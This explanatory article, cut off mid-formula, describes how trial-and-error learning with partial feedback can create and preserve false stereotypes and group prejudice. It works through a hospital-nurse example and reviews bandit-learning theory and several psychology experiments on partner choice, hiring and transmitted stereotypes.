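# Can reinforcement learning in social settings entrench prejudice from inferred but false traits?

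## How a learner can form a false belief about a group and keep it

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The term refers both to a branch of machine learning and to a family of psychological models of how people and animals learn by trial and error. In social settings, the action is often choosing whom to trust, hire or lend to. The learner then sees how the people it chose behaved, but not how the others would have behaved. It can therefore form a false belief about a whole group, act on that belief, and never see the evidence that would correct it. This can happen without hostility towards the group or careless reasoning. It is harder to say how much of the prejudice found outside models and laboratories arises this way.

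A nurse who has just joined a large hospital sometimes needs to get out of a shift. She can ask someone from the surgical ward to cover it in return for covering one of theirs later, which saves her a full shift if they keep the bargain and nothing if they do not. Or she can go to the staffing office, which always gives her half a shift's credit. Surgical staff wear green, so she can tell where a colleague works but not whether he keeps his promises. If she decides from the uniform that he does not, she has ascribed to him an *inferred trait*, a characteristic that she takes from a label or cue without having observed it. Her belief that surgical staff in general are unreliable is a *stereotype*, a belief about what traits the members of a social group have. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. *Prejudice*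 is a preference for or against people because of their group, after taking their own behaviour into account. Stereotype and prejudice can each occur without the other. The nurse might hold the stereotype and swap with surgical staff anyway, or avoid them while believing nothing in particular about them.

Her *prior* is what she expects before she has any experience of her own. A *value estimate* is the reward she currently expects from a swap, and her *policy* is her rule for choosing an action in each situation. She gets *partial feedback* because she sees only the outcome of the option she chose. When she uses the office, she does not learn what the surgical colleague would have done. *Exploration* would be trying a surgical colleague now and then in order to learn, even though the office currently looks better to her.

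Many models of reinforcement learning change the value estimate by one simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome and what she expected, and the *learning rate* sets how far one new outcome moves the estimate. If her estimate is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, a broken promise (reward 0) lowers the estimate to 0.4 and a kept one (reward 1) raises it to 0.6. The rule changes an estimate only when she observes a reward, so her estimate of the surgical ward stays the same when she goes to the office.

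### A worked example

Suppose that surgical staff in fact keep their promises 70% of the time. A swap is then worth 0.7 on average against the office's certain 0.5, and the best policy is always to swap. The nurse does not know this. She starts from a uniform prior, meaning that she treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s kept promises and f broken ones, her estimate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

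This standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes is the update rule with a learning rate that shrinks with each swap, from one third at the first to a quarter at the second, a fifth at the third, and so on. She swaps if the estimate is at least 0.5 and otherwise goes to the office, with no exploration.

A little algebra shows that the estimate falls below 0.5 exactly when f is larger than s. So she stops dealing with the ward at the moment when broken promises first outnumber kept ones. Call the chance that this ever happens r. With probability 0.3 it happens at the first swap. With probability 0.7 the first swap goes well and she is one ahead, and then she has to lose that lead and afterwards fall one further. Each of those drops has the same chance r, because each is a fall of one from wherever she stands. Hence

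r = 0.3 + 0.7 r²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. Kept promises are more common than broken ones, so her lead tends to grow, and the smaller solution is the right one. The chance that she ever stops is therefore 3/7, or about 43%.

| Swaps before she stops | Chance | Estimate she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.43 |
| 7 or more | 3.9% | 0.44 to just under 0.50 |
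| Never stops | 57.1% | approaches 0.70 |

Of the nurses who ever give up on the ward, seven in ten do so after a single swap. An estimate of 0.33 is reasonable after one broken promise, but it is less than half the true figure. Because a nurse who gives up makes no more swaps, she keeps that estimate for as long as she works there, and loses a fifth of a shift on average each time she passes up a swap.

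The 43% chance of giving up depends on how often the group's members cooperate and on the nurse's prior. If members cooperate at a rate p above one half, the chance is (1 − p)/p, which is 11% at a rate of 90% and 82% at a rate of 55%. A nurse who starts as if she had already seen two kept promises has to fall three steps instead of one, so her chance of giving up is (3/7)³, or about 8%. One who starts as if she had already seen a broken promise never makes a first swap. A constant learning rate makes giving up more likely in the long run. At a rate of 0.1, seven broken promises in a row push any estimate below 0.5, and a run of that length eventually occurs.

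Suppose the hospital also has a medical ward, whose staff wear blue and also keep 70% of their promises. The nurse compares each ward separately with the office, using only that ward's record. She ends up trusting both wards with a chance of 16 in 49, shunning both with a chance of 9 in 49, and trusting one but shunning the other with a chance of 24 in 49. Nearly half of such nurses would therefore end with a settled preference between two groups that do not differ, which is prejudice in the sense given above. The same mechanism operates in experiments where people choose partners from four identical groups, and in an economic model of employers who learn only from the people they hire.

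Luck alone decides which ward loses, so across many nurses who learn separately the errors would roughly cancel. A prejudice that most of them share needs a further cause, such as a common prior or a common record. A common record holds more data than one nurse's experience, but an unlucky start in it can still mislead everyone who relies on it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a model in which each newcomer sees everything that happened to earlier ones and then makes several choices in a row, which gives her some reason of her own to explore. The paper proves that in every instance of its main model, there is a positive probability that the group as a whole gives up on the better option after a handful of trials, though it does not establish that this probability is large.

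Full feedback removes the error. Suppose the hospital published, for every shift that went to the office, whether the surgical colleague would have kept the promise. The nurse could then update her estimate whichever option she took. If she had seen one more broken promise than kept ones, she would need 2.5 further observations on average for the two counts to be equal, and she would then start swapping again. She might stop swapping a few more times early on, but her estimate would approach 0.7 and the shunning would eventually end for good.

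### Why low estimates last and high ones do not

The nurse's starting estimate of 0.5 is too high for a ward that keeps only 30% of its promises, so she tries it. Broken promises will eventually outnumber kept ones, after 2.5 swaps on average, and she will stop. Unlike her avoidance of a good ward, which can last forever, her trust in a bad one is therefore always temporary.

People find out when they have overrated something because they return to it, but they stay away from what they underrate. Researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after work by Jerker Denrell and James March in 2001. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applied the idea to first impressions. A bad impression is less likely to change than a good one because it makes further contact less likely.

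Reducing contact without ending it can also produce a false belief. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered a learner who takes fewer samples of what looks bad. In his example, payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The extra draws shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, but a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Over many such learners, the final average is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end below the truth, even though each one simply averages the payoffs it has drawn. The error fades if they keep sampling, whereas the nurse has stopped.

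Denrell found that giving small samples less weight only partly corrects this bias. Bayesian learners, who weigh each observation by how informative it is, hold beliefs that are correct on average across the whole population of learners. But most of them still end up too pessimistic (53.4% in one simulation and 57.7% in another with noisier payoffs), and a minority with well-founded high estimates offsets them in the average. If learners decide the number of samples in advance, they are equally likely to be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

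The same asymmetry appears in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation. Q-learning tends to overestimate these values. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out that this can help, because an agent tends to try actions it overestimates, whereas too low an estimate can prevent it from ever learning that part of its environment is valuable. In a small test problem, a variant of Q-learning that underestimates values settled on an inferior policy.

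Experiments with people show the same pattern, although the clearest ones tested attitudes to beans rather than to groups of people. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), students played a computer game in which they saw 36 kinds of bean, three times each, and chose whether to eat them. Good beans gave energy, bad beans took away the same amount, and players learned a bean's value only by eating it. Afterwards, the 88 players in the first experiment classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. A second experiment, with 208 students, showed half of them what each rejected bean would have done. The gap disappeared in that half, which suggests that it came from missing feedback rather than from bad events making a deeper impression.

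In another experiment, which comes closer to prejudice, players read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that described one class of beans as good or as bad. Players wrongly told that the beans were good ate them, and by the fourth occasion they avoided them as often as players given correct advice. Most of those wrongly told that the beans were bad kept avoiding them and never learned that they were good. The advice had to be credible, however. In an earlier version with a milder note, only about half the players acted on it at first, and only they showed the effect.

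A simulation can show how much of this comes from avoidance alone. In *Prejudiced learning*, Eiser, Stafford and Fazio trained a small neural network on the same task, adjusting it only after it "ate" a bean. They made it less ready to eat one class of good beans for the first 300 of 5,000 rounds, then phased this handicap out by round 900. At the end it classified only 32% of those beans correctly, against 90% without the handicap. The opposite handicap, which made the network readier to eat one class of bad beans, had no lasting effect. In another version they left the choices alone and made the network learn more slowly from good beans that it "expected" to be bad, as a person might discount a pleasant surprise. This gave 50% correct, and the two handicaps together gave 10%. The strength of each handicap was arbitrary and each condition had only ten runs, so the figures show the direction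 of the effect but are a poor guide to its size in people.

Learning about people might differ from learning about beans, since people can have feelings about the players. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game for money. Participants greatly underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy. Those who learned the truth about every stranger became less cynical than those who learned it only about the ones they had trusted, but they remained somewhat cynical.

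If avoidance protects false beliefs, contact that people did not choose should correct those beliefs more than contact they chose. A review of 515 studies by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, which Eiser and colleagues discuss, is consistent with this prediction. More contact between groups went with less prejudice, with an average correlation of about −0.21 across the studies and −0.28 where participants had no choice about the contact. These correlations cannot show that missing feedback is the reason, but they count against the explanation that only unprejudiced people seek contact.

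Feedback has two limits. In the bean experiments, it closed the gap for beans that players had met, but even with full feedback they still judged unfamiliar beans too harshly. A new member of a group is in some respects like an unfamiliar bean. The second limit is that an outcome can change the learner's estimate of one person without changing the estimate of the group. *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments in which participants learned the political opinions of several people, one of whom differed from the rest. When that person differed on a quarter of the issues, participants placed them in a subgroup. When the person differed on half or more, participants treated them as outside the group. Similarly, the nurse may learn that one surgical colleague is very reliable, treat him as an exception, and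 leave her estimate of the ward unchanged.

### Beliefs that go untested and beliefs that make themselves true

Once the nurse has stopped swapping, nothing she sees contradicts her. She expects half a shift from the office and gets it. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined it as a situation in which every player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best against the others' actual strategies. The nurse's avoidance does not meet that condition, because surgical staff would keep 70% of their promises and she would gain by asking them.

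A *self-confirming belief* is a false belief that survives because the behaviour it leads to never produces evidence against it. Research on learning algorithms has arrived at much the same idea. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied a learner that always takes the option that looks best on present data. They call a false belief about the rewards a "decoy" if it recommends an inferior option but is right about what that option yields. The nurse's belief that the office gives 0.5 and the surgical ward 0.33 is a decoy, because it favours the office, the worse option, and is right about what the office gives. For problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns, the paper proves that such a learner can get stuck forever if a decoy exists and does well in the long run if none exists. The chance of getting stuck may be very small. Background knowledge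 sometimes rules decoys out. If the nurse knew that the office and the ward were worth 1.2 in total, she could work out from her experience of the office alone that the ward was worth 0.7.

A *self-fulfilling belief* changes how other people behave until their behaviour matches it. Suppose the nurse and her friends are curt with surgical staff and refuse them small favours, and surgical staff respond by breaking more of their promises to the group, so the share they keep falls from 70% to 30%. Her belief was false when she formed it and is now accurate. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* simulates a milder example, in which two groups start with no real opinion about lattes and no association with the drink. By the end, a stereotype has formed and opinions have split along group lines. The paper relates this to the idea that people unconsciously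 conform to what others expect of their group.

Self-confirming and self-fulfilling beliefs differ in what a test would show. A few trial swaps would undermine a nurse's self-confirming belief about a ward, but would support a self-fulfilling one and leave her more certain of it, even if she tried them in good faith. To undo a self-fulfilling belief, she would have to change how she treats the ward and give its staff time to respond. Both kinds of belief can be part of a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. Her decisions leave the data missing in the self-confirming case and change the behaviour that the data describe in the self-fulfilling case.

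### Three ways for a belief about a trait to be wrong

The belief may be wrong about the group, as in the nurse's original mistake of putting surgical staff at 33% when the figure is 70%. Exploration or full feedback corrects this mistake, provided that she uses what she sees to update her estimate for the group.

A belief about a group may be true on average and false of an individual member. Suppose that 40% of surgical staff always keep their promises and the rest never do. She is right that a swap with a random member of the ward is worth less than the office, but wrong about the colleague in front of her if he is one of the 40%. Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when someone treats an individual according to what they believe is the group's average, whether or not that belief is correct. More data about the ward would confirm her policy without showing her whether he keeps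 his promises. To learn that, she needs a separate record of his conduct, which she cannot begin while she avoids dealing with him because of his uniform.

A belief may also describe a group's behaviour accurately, but only because of how its members are treated. Surgical staff who now break 70% of their promises to the nurse and her friends would keep most of their promises to someone who treated them decently. An accurate record would show the broken promises, but reading it as evidence of character would be a mistake. No amount of data gathered under the present treatment can show whether character or treatment is the cause, because both explanations predict the same record.

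A stereotype can be wrong in several of these ways at once. Curt treatment might lower the ward's true rate from 70% to 45% while the nurse's estimate stays at 33%. Full feedback would raise her estimate to 45%, but that is still below the office's 0.5, so she would keep avoiding the ward even though her estimate was accurate.

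## People choosing partners from four identical groups

The nurse who compared two equally reliable wards ended up trusting one and shunning the other nearly half the time. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) tested whether people do something similar with four groups. Online participants imagined growing a small business in the fictional Toma City with help from members of four made-up groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they picked one person, always someone new, and earned a point worth one cent if that person helped. In the conditions most relevant here, members of every group helped 90% of the time, and participants were told nothing about the groups beforehand. Participants belonged to none of the groups, so loyalty to their own group cannot explain any preference they formed. They had to pick someone every round, whereas the nurse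 could turn to a staffing office instead.

### How a learner settles on a favourite

The nurse always took the option that currently looked better. The learner that Bai, Fiske and Griffiths simulated explores more, using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each group it keeps a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible helping rate is, from 0 to 100%. Two numbers, written (a, b), set the shape of the curve. Both start at 1, and each success adds one to a while each failure adds one to b. The learner's estimate for the group is a/(a + b), which is the nurse's formula in another notation.

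In every round, the learner draws one helping rate at random from each group's curve and picks the group with the highest draw. It then sees whether the person from that group helped, and updates only that group's curve. A group it knows little about has a wide curve, which sometimes produces a high draw, so the learner keeps trying unfamiliar groups. In effect, it picks each group with the probability that the group has the highest helping rate, given the evidence so far.

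All four groups start at (1, 1), each with an estimate of 0.5. Suppose the first draw happens to favour the red group and the red person helps. Red moves to (2, 1), and its estimate rises to 0.67. If the learner picks red again and succeeds again, red moves to (3, 1), with an estimate of 0.75, while the other groups stay at 0.5.

A draw from an untried group is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that the draws from all three untried groups fall below some value x is x³. Averaging x³ over red's curve gives the chance that red has the highest draw and is chosen next.

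| Red's record | Red's curve | Estimate | Chance of picking red next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tried | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 25% |
| One success | (2, 1) | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two successes | (3, 1) | 0.75 | 50% |
| One success, one failure | (2, 2) | 0.50 | 20% |
| One failure | (1, 2) | 0.33 | 10% |

After ten successes and no failures, the chance would be 79% if the other groups were still untried. High rewards matter because they make such runs common. At a helping rate of 90%, the first group the learner tries will probably do well, and the learner will probably return to it. At a rate of 10%, the first group usually fails, its chance of being picked next falls to one in ten, and the learner usually tries another group. Equal rewards matter because they leave no noticeably better group for the learner to switch to. Exploration never stops completely, since an untried group can always produce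 a high draw, but over 40 rounds it becomes rare.

In 50 simulated games, the learner using Thompson sampling concentrated on one group and rated it above the others. A learner that picked groups at random met all four equally often and estimated their rates more accurately. The best possible plan for a game of limited length gave results consistent with Thompson sampling's, so the concentration is not unique to that method.

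Unlike the nurse who avoids a good ward, this learner loses nothing by settling early, because its favourite group really is as good as any other. Its beliefs about the neglected groups are wrong and self-confirming, but it has no incentive to correct them because knowing the truth would not improve its choices. Any loss falls on the people it passes over.

### What the participants did

The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions, so the main comparison involves only 100 of them: 55 who chose their partners freely and 45 to whom the program assigned partners at random. Everyone in the random condition met each group ten times. Free choosers met their favourite group 22 times on average and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. These averages are approximate, since they add up to 44 instead of 40. The chance that two of a person's encounters, picked at random, involved different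 groups was 75% in the random condition and 52% among free choosers.

Afterwards, participants estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point. The right answer was 90 for all four groups. Participants who chose their partners gave average estimates of 86, 67, 57 and 42, from the best-rated group to the worst. Participants with random partners gave 93, 88, 83 and 76.

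The random condition also shows a gap of 17 points, although nothing in it favoured any group. Much of this gap comes from ranking. Favourites differed from person to person, so the researchers had to rank each participant's groups before averaging, which produces a gap whenever the guesses are uneven. Luck alone would make them uneven. Someone who met each group ten times and remembered every outcome would on average see a success rate of about 98% in the luckiest group and 80% in the unluckiest. Free choosers had a gap of 44 points, so the effect of free choice is the 27 points above the random condition.

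Their estimate of 42 for the lowest group is lower than one might expect from missing information alone. The simulated learner's estimate starts at 0.5 before any encounters and would be 0.71 after four successes in five. The average of five encounters includes people who met the group once or never, some of whom may have left after a bad start, but participants still seem to have been more pessimistic than the model. Their answers are also hard to interpret, because someone who answers "50 out of 100" for a group they barely met may believe its members are unreliable or may have no idea. Their ratings of the groups' warmth and competence help somewhat in interpreting these answers, since they also differed more among free choosers than in the random condition, though by a smaller margin.

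The second experiment repeated the comparison with 2,005 people, about 500 in each of four conditions. In two of these, participants made no choices and instead watched a sequence of choices from a free chooser's game. One condition showed the choices with their original results, and the other showed them with the results shuffled.

| Condition | Estimates, from highest to lowest group | Gap | Excess over random |
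|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 22 | – |
| Free choice | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 32 | 10 |
| Watched choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 35 | 13 |
| Watched choices, results shuffled | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 32 | 10 |

Participants who watched somebody else's choices and results drew slightly larger distinctions between the groups than those who chose freely, which the researchers had not predicted. This rules out one explanation of the first experiment, that people grow attached to a group because they chose it themselves. The distortion comes from the sample of experience, so people who observe someone else's sample acquire it too.

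Shuffling tests whether it matters which group each result came from. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths measured spread by the standard deviation of a participant's four estimates, and found that shuffling removed a little over a quarter of the watchers' excess over the random condition. They rightly conclude that the rewards attached to the choices matter, as well as the choices themselves. But most of the excess remained after shuffling, and most of it seems to come from seeing some groups much more often than others.

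The effect was also much smaller in the second experiment, where the excess gap fell from 27 points to 10 and the difference in standard deviation fell from 11.4 points to 4.1. The second experiment gives the better estimate of the effect's size because its comparison included ten times as many people. Free choice reliably made identical groups look different, but about two thirds of the gap that free choosers reported also appeared among people who had not chosen anyone.

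### From one favourite to a stereotype for each group

Real stereotypes usually mix good and bad traits. People may regard one group as capable but cold and another as kind but not very able. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) asked whether the same process could produce such mixed beliefs when participants hired people for different jobs.

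The researchers first had 100 people rate 24 occupations and kept 20 that fell into four clear clusters, such as high-status jobs that require trust (doctor, teacher) and low-status jobs that require less trust (janitor, cashier). Then 403 participants played hiring consultants for the mayor of Toma City. About half recommended a member of one of four groups for each of 40 openings and saw whether the person suited the job. The rest watched the mayor pick groups at random. Members of every group succeeded 90% of the time in every job.

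The simulated learner carries experience over from one job to similar ones. Each job is scored +1 or −1 on status and on trust. For each group, the learner estimates a status weight and a trust weight, multiplies them by the job's scores, and turns the sum into a predicted chance of success. It chooses between groups by Thompson sampling on the weights. If a group does well as a doctor, both its weights go up, which raises its predicted success as a veterinarian and lowers it as a janitor. Soon the learner is giving each group its own kind of job, and the weights look like beliefs about competence and trustworthiness.

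Some of this specialisation is built into the model. Success in one job automatically counts against a group in jobs with the opposite scores, and no setting of the weights can represent a group that is better than the others at everything. The participants are better evidence, because they also gave different groups different kinds of work without being bound by the model's equations. One participant sent mostly Aimas to high-status, high-trust jobs and mostly Rekus to low-status, low-trust ones, and afterwards rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither. Some participants showed weaker patterns. When participants distributed new applicants, 100 from each group, those who had done their own hiring again matched groups to jobs more narrowly than those who had watched the mayor.

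The beliefs changed less than the choices. Participants who hired scored 1.86 on a measure of how far apart they placed the four groups in warmth and competence, and those who watched the mayor scored 1.53. According to the supplement to *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 1,000 (p = 0.008), although the paper reports p < 0.001. The difference was larger for how economically successful and how helpful the groups seemed, at 2.64 against 1.89. As in the earlier game, people whose experience favoured no group still saw the groups as different, and free choice made the perceived differences larger.

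### Random partners and other remedies

Random assignment is the most direct remedy, since it gives every group the same number of trials regardless of early results. When the groups are equal, people receive help as often as they would by choosing partners themselves. When the groups differ, people can receive much less help. If the four groups helped 10, 30, 50 and 90% of the time, random partners would help 45% of the time, half as often as the best group. An employer or lender would also have to accept some decisions that don't follow its own judgement.

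Bai and colleagues tried three gentler or more indirect ways of getting people to explore, with 807 new participants:

- A diversity bonus paid one extra point the first time a participant recommended a group for a given kind of job, half a point the second time, a third of a point the third time, and so on.
- In a harsher city, every group succeeded in only 10% of jobs, and the instructions did not mention it.
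- "Travel restrictions" made two randomly chosen groups unavailable in 90% of rounds, so that participants often could not pick their favourite.

All three remedies clearly spread the hiring more evenly, but their effects on belief were weaker. The gap between the groups in perceived warmth and competence fell by about a third in the harsher city, and by less than a fifth with the bonus or the restrictions. Because they were testing three remedies, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0167. The bonus and the restrictions met that threshold in the simplest analysis (0.009 and 0.011). When the researchers adjusted for participants' age, education and similar characteristics, the bonus was borderline (0.017) and the restrictions did not meet the threshold (0.021).

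The most effective remedy worked by making nearly everyone fail, so it is also the hardest to use. It may have brought the groups closer together partly by making them all look equally bad. The researchers suggest testing candidates on harder tasks as a practical version. They also expect institutions to resist paying for diversity, and they see an ethical problem in randomly withholding opportunities from people.

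### Early success and early failure

In Toma City, a false belief about one group usually comes from a good early experience with another. In *Avoidance Begets Avoidance*, Allidina and Cunningham (2021) found across five studies that negative first encounters with some members of a group could lead participants to avoid the whole group. When participants could learn about people only by approaching them, this avoidance kept their beliefs from being corrected, which is known as the hot stove effect.

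Allidina and Cunningham also fitted learning models to participants' full history of rewards and found that avoiding a group made people more likely to avoid it again. In the nurse's case, each visit to the staffing office would make the next more likely, somewhat like a habit, even if her estimate of the surgical ward didn't change. There was some initial evidence that this effect could strengthen avoidance without changing what participants said they believed. Prejudice would then grow without any change in the stereotype, and a questionnaire about beliefs would not detect it.

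Bad encounters with real groups are also associated with avoidance. *When contact goes wrong* (Meleady and Forder, 2019) reports a survey in which people in Britain who had had negative contact with European immigrants were more prejudiced against them and more inclined to avoid them in future. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the negative contact came before the prejudice and avoidance.

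The Thompson sampler lets us compare the effects of a group's own failure and a rival's success. At the start, it has a 25% chance of picking each group. If red succeeds in the first round, the chance for each of the other groups falls to 20%. If red fails, red's own chance falls to 10%. A failure therefore hurts a group more than a rival's success does. But when everyone helps 90% of the time, nine in ten first encounters are successes, so most of the neglect in Toma City comes from the many small disadvantages that rivals' successes create.

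The effect of a failure also depends on the alternatives. A learner with nobody reliable to turn to moves on to the next group after a failure, which is why the harsher city produced more exploration. The nurse can turn to the office instead, so she can stop exploring after a failure.

The two kinds of false belief also differ in how easily new experience corrects them. One encounter with an untried group will probably go well, raising its estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. A group that failed its only trial needs one success to return to 0.5 and two more to reach 0.67. Assigning partners at random would provide these encounters in either case. But if avoidance has become a habit, people may keep avoiding a group for some time after their opinion of it has improved.

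### Real differences and shared favourites

Participants judged the groups more accurately when the groups differed. With helping rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90%, participants who chose freely found the best group and came closer to the true rates, though they still misjudged the groups they met least. Differences that large are easy to discover, but the supplement to *Costly Exploration* gives an example with smaller ones. The best group for each kind of job was meant to succeed 90% of the time and the others 80%. The simulated learner gave almost every job of a given kind to a single group, and for three of the four kinds, that group was 8 or 9 points worse than the best one. The supplement describes this as exaggerating a real difference, but in those three cases the learner favored a group that was not the best.

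A more serious limit is that each participant's favourite group depended on whom they happened to meet first, so one might come to prefer Tufas and another Wekis. Like the errors of nurses who learn separately, these preferences would largely cancel out, so the experiments cannot by themselves explain a stereotype that a whole society shares. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths acknowledge this and suggest that people may pass their impressions on to each other.

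Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested that suggestion in networks of simulated learners, language models and people. In the human version, 2,000 participants in networks of ten hired from ten groups over 50 rounds. Some saw only their own results, while others saw every choice and outcome in their network. When all the groups were equally good, sharing results made the final hires far more concentrated. In more than 78% of games with sharing, a single group received over half of the hires in the last round. Sharing did not increase the number of successful hires. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and finds the same pattern.

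When one group really was better, sharing experience helped people find it sooner and raised their earnings by 17%. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) found a similar benefit in a game about risk with 585 people. Trial and error had made many of them too cautious, and the influence of others led them towards risks worth taking.

In Gao and Bai's simulations, making the learners more exploratory or starting them with optimistic priors reduced the concentration but did not remove it. Their result explains agreement within a network better than agreement across a society, because separate networks can settle on different favourites for the same arbitrary reasons that separate people do.

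## People told a stereotype before they learn from experience

Participants in Toma City knew nothing about the four groups when they arrived. Outside the laboratory, people usually hear something about a group before they meet its members, and many of them hear the same thing. Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, examined how such a message affects what people learn from later experience. (Instrumental learning means learning from the rewards of one's own actions.) In eight experiments, participants given a short description of two groups came to prefer one of them, and still preferred it after 160 rounds of evidence to the contrary.

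### The sharing game

Participants read that they would play for money with people from two groups. Group A came from an affluent place with little crime, and others often saw its members as trustworthy, honest and generous. Group B came from a poor place with high unemployment and serious crime, and others often saw its members as hostile and dishonest. The researchers modelled these descriptions on American stereotypes of White and Black people. They used letters and avatars in blue or green clothes to keep participants' existing beliefs about real groups from affecting the experiment.

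Each group had four players, who shared a point 70, 60, 40 and 30% of the time, so the two groups were equally generous. In each of 160 training rounds, the participant saw one player from each group, pairing a 70% sharer with a 30% sharer or a 60% sharer with a 40% sharer. The participant picked one within two seconds and saw whether that player shared. Participants read in the instructions that individuals differed and that they would earn the most money by learning who shared most. The next 96 rounds were a test, which paired every member of one group with every member of the other. Participants got no feedback in these rounds but still earned money for picking players who shared.

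In Study 1, participants learned a good deal about the individual players and mostly picked the more generous one. They also favoured the group that the researchers had praised (B = 0.52). B is a logistic regression coefficient, and a value of zero would mean that group made no difference after accounting for each player's sharing rate. The effect is therefore prejudice in the sense used here. It appeared in all six experiments in which participants read the descriptions, and in two others in which they only watched someone who had read them.

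| Study | People | What was different | Group effect (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | Laboratory | 0.52 |
| 2 | 62 | Online | 0.79 |
| 3 | 87 | Online, with a trust game afterwards | 0.48 |
| 4 | 105 | Descriptions did not mention wealth | 0.36 |
| 6 | 106 | Instructions to ignore the descriptions | 0.57 |
| 7 | 154 | The same, with a quiz to check understanding | 0.44 |
| 5 | 124 | Watched players from Study 2 | 0.32 |
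| 8 | 154 | Watched players from Study 7 | 0.19 |

The size of the effect is easier to see in *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (Schultner, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) than in these coefficients. The paper reused games from this line of experiments. In one set of games, players had picked the praised group 53.8% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. A few words of description thus shifted the average choice slightly, but many players had no preference or the opposite one, and the standard deviation was 12.7 percentage points.

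Warning people did not remove the effect. In Study 6, the researchers told participants that the descriptions were common but unreliable stereotypes and instructed them to focus only on how each player behaved. In Study 7, participants also had to pass a quiz on this instruction before starting. The group effects, 0.57 and 0.44, were no smaller than the 0.36 in Study 4, which had no warning. This comparison is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive the warning.

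The trust game in Study 3 gave a different result. After the sharing game, participants could entrust part of their winnings to each player. The researchers would quadruple the sum, and the return would depend on how that player had behaved earlier. Participants entrusted more to players who had shared more, but not reliably more to the praised group (B = 0.63, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 1.45). Schultner and colleagues conclude that people can keep a stereotype out of a deliberate decision while it still affects their quick choices.

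That may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the preference itself. The interval is compatible with a real effect in the direction of the stereotype. The two tasks also differed in several ways, since the trust game had no time limit and asked people to choose among ten amounts instead of between two players. And the stereotype did affect one deliberate answer, because the same people gave higher figures for the praised group when the researchers asked how often each player had shared. Adjusting for those figures reduced the group effect on choices from 0.48 to 0.21, so only part of the preference was associated with a mistaken belief that people could report.

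The false belief survived because participants gave the evidence against it too little weight. Missing feedback cannot easily explain these results. Participants knew that exactly one of the two players would share in each round, so they could work out from any result what the other player would have done. Their own choices kept producing evidence against the belief, so it was not self-confirming in the strict sense. It was not self-fulfilling either, because the program fixed the sharing rates regardless of how participants treated the players.

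### A separate prior and learning rate for each group

To find out how this happened, the researchers fitted several learning models to each participant's choices. The best one uses the nurse's update rule, but with a separate learning rate for each group. Members of the praised group start with a positive estimate and members of the other group with an equally large negative one. When two players appear, the model turns their estimates into a probability of choosing each:

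chance of picking player 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(estimate 1 − estimate 2)/β))

The number β sets how closely choices follow the estimates. If β is 0.2, a player whose estimate is 0.2 higher has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose estimate is 0.4 higher has an 88% chance. A larger β brings both chances closer to 50%.

The main rivals each represent an older idea about stereotypes.

| Model | Starting estimates | Learning |
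|---|---|---|
| Stereotype learning | Differ by group | A separate rate for each group |
| Bookkeeping | Differ by group | One rate for both groups |
| Individuation | The same | One rate for both groups |
| Classic stereotyping | Differ by group | None |

In the bookkeeping model, experience gradually replaces the stereotype, while in the individuation model people ignore the stereotype from the start. The stereotype learning model fitted better than both of these and several other reinforcement learning and Bayesian models, and the model with no learning fitted worst. Combined data from the first three studies linked the preference to lower starting estimates for the disparaged group and to too little change in those estimates afterwards.

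The nurse's case shows why the second point matters. Suppose a colleague warns her about the surgical ward before her first shift, so she starts with an estimate of 0.3 when the truth is 0.7. Suppose also that the staffing office is closed for a while, so she has to swap and sees the results. Each outcome removes, on average, a fraction of her remaining error equal to the learning rate. After n outcomes, the average error is

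starting error × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

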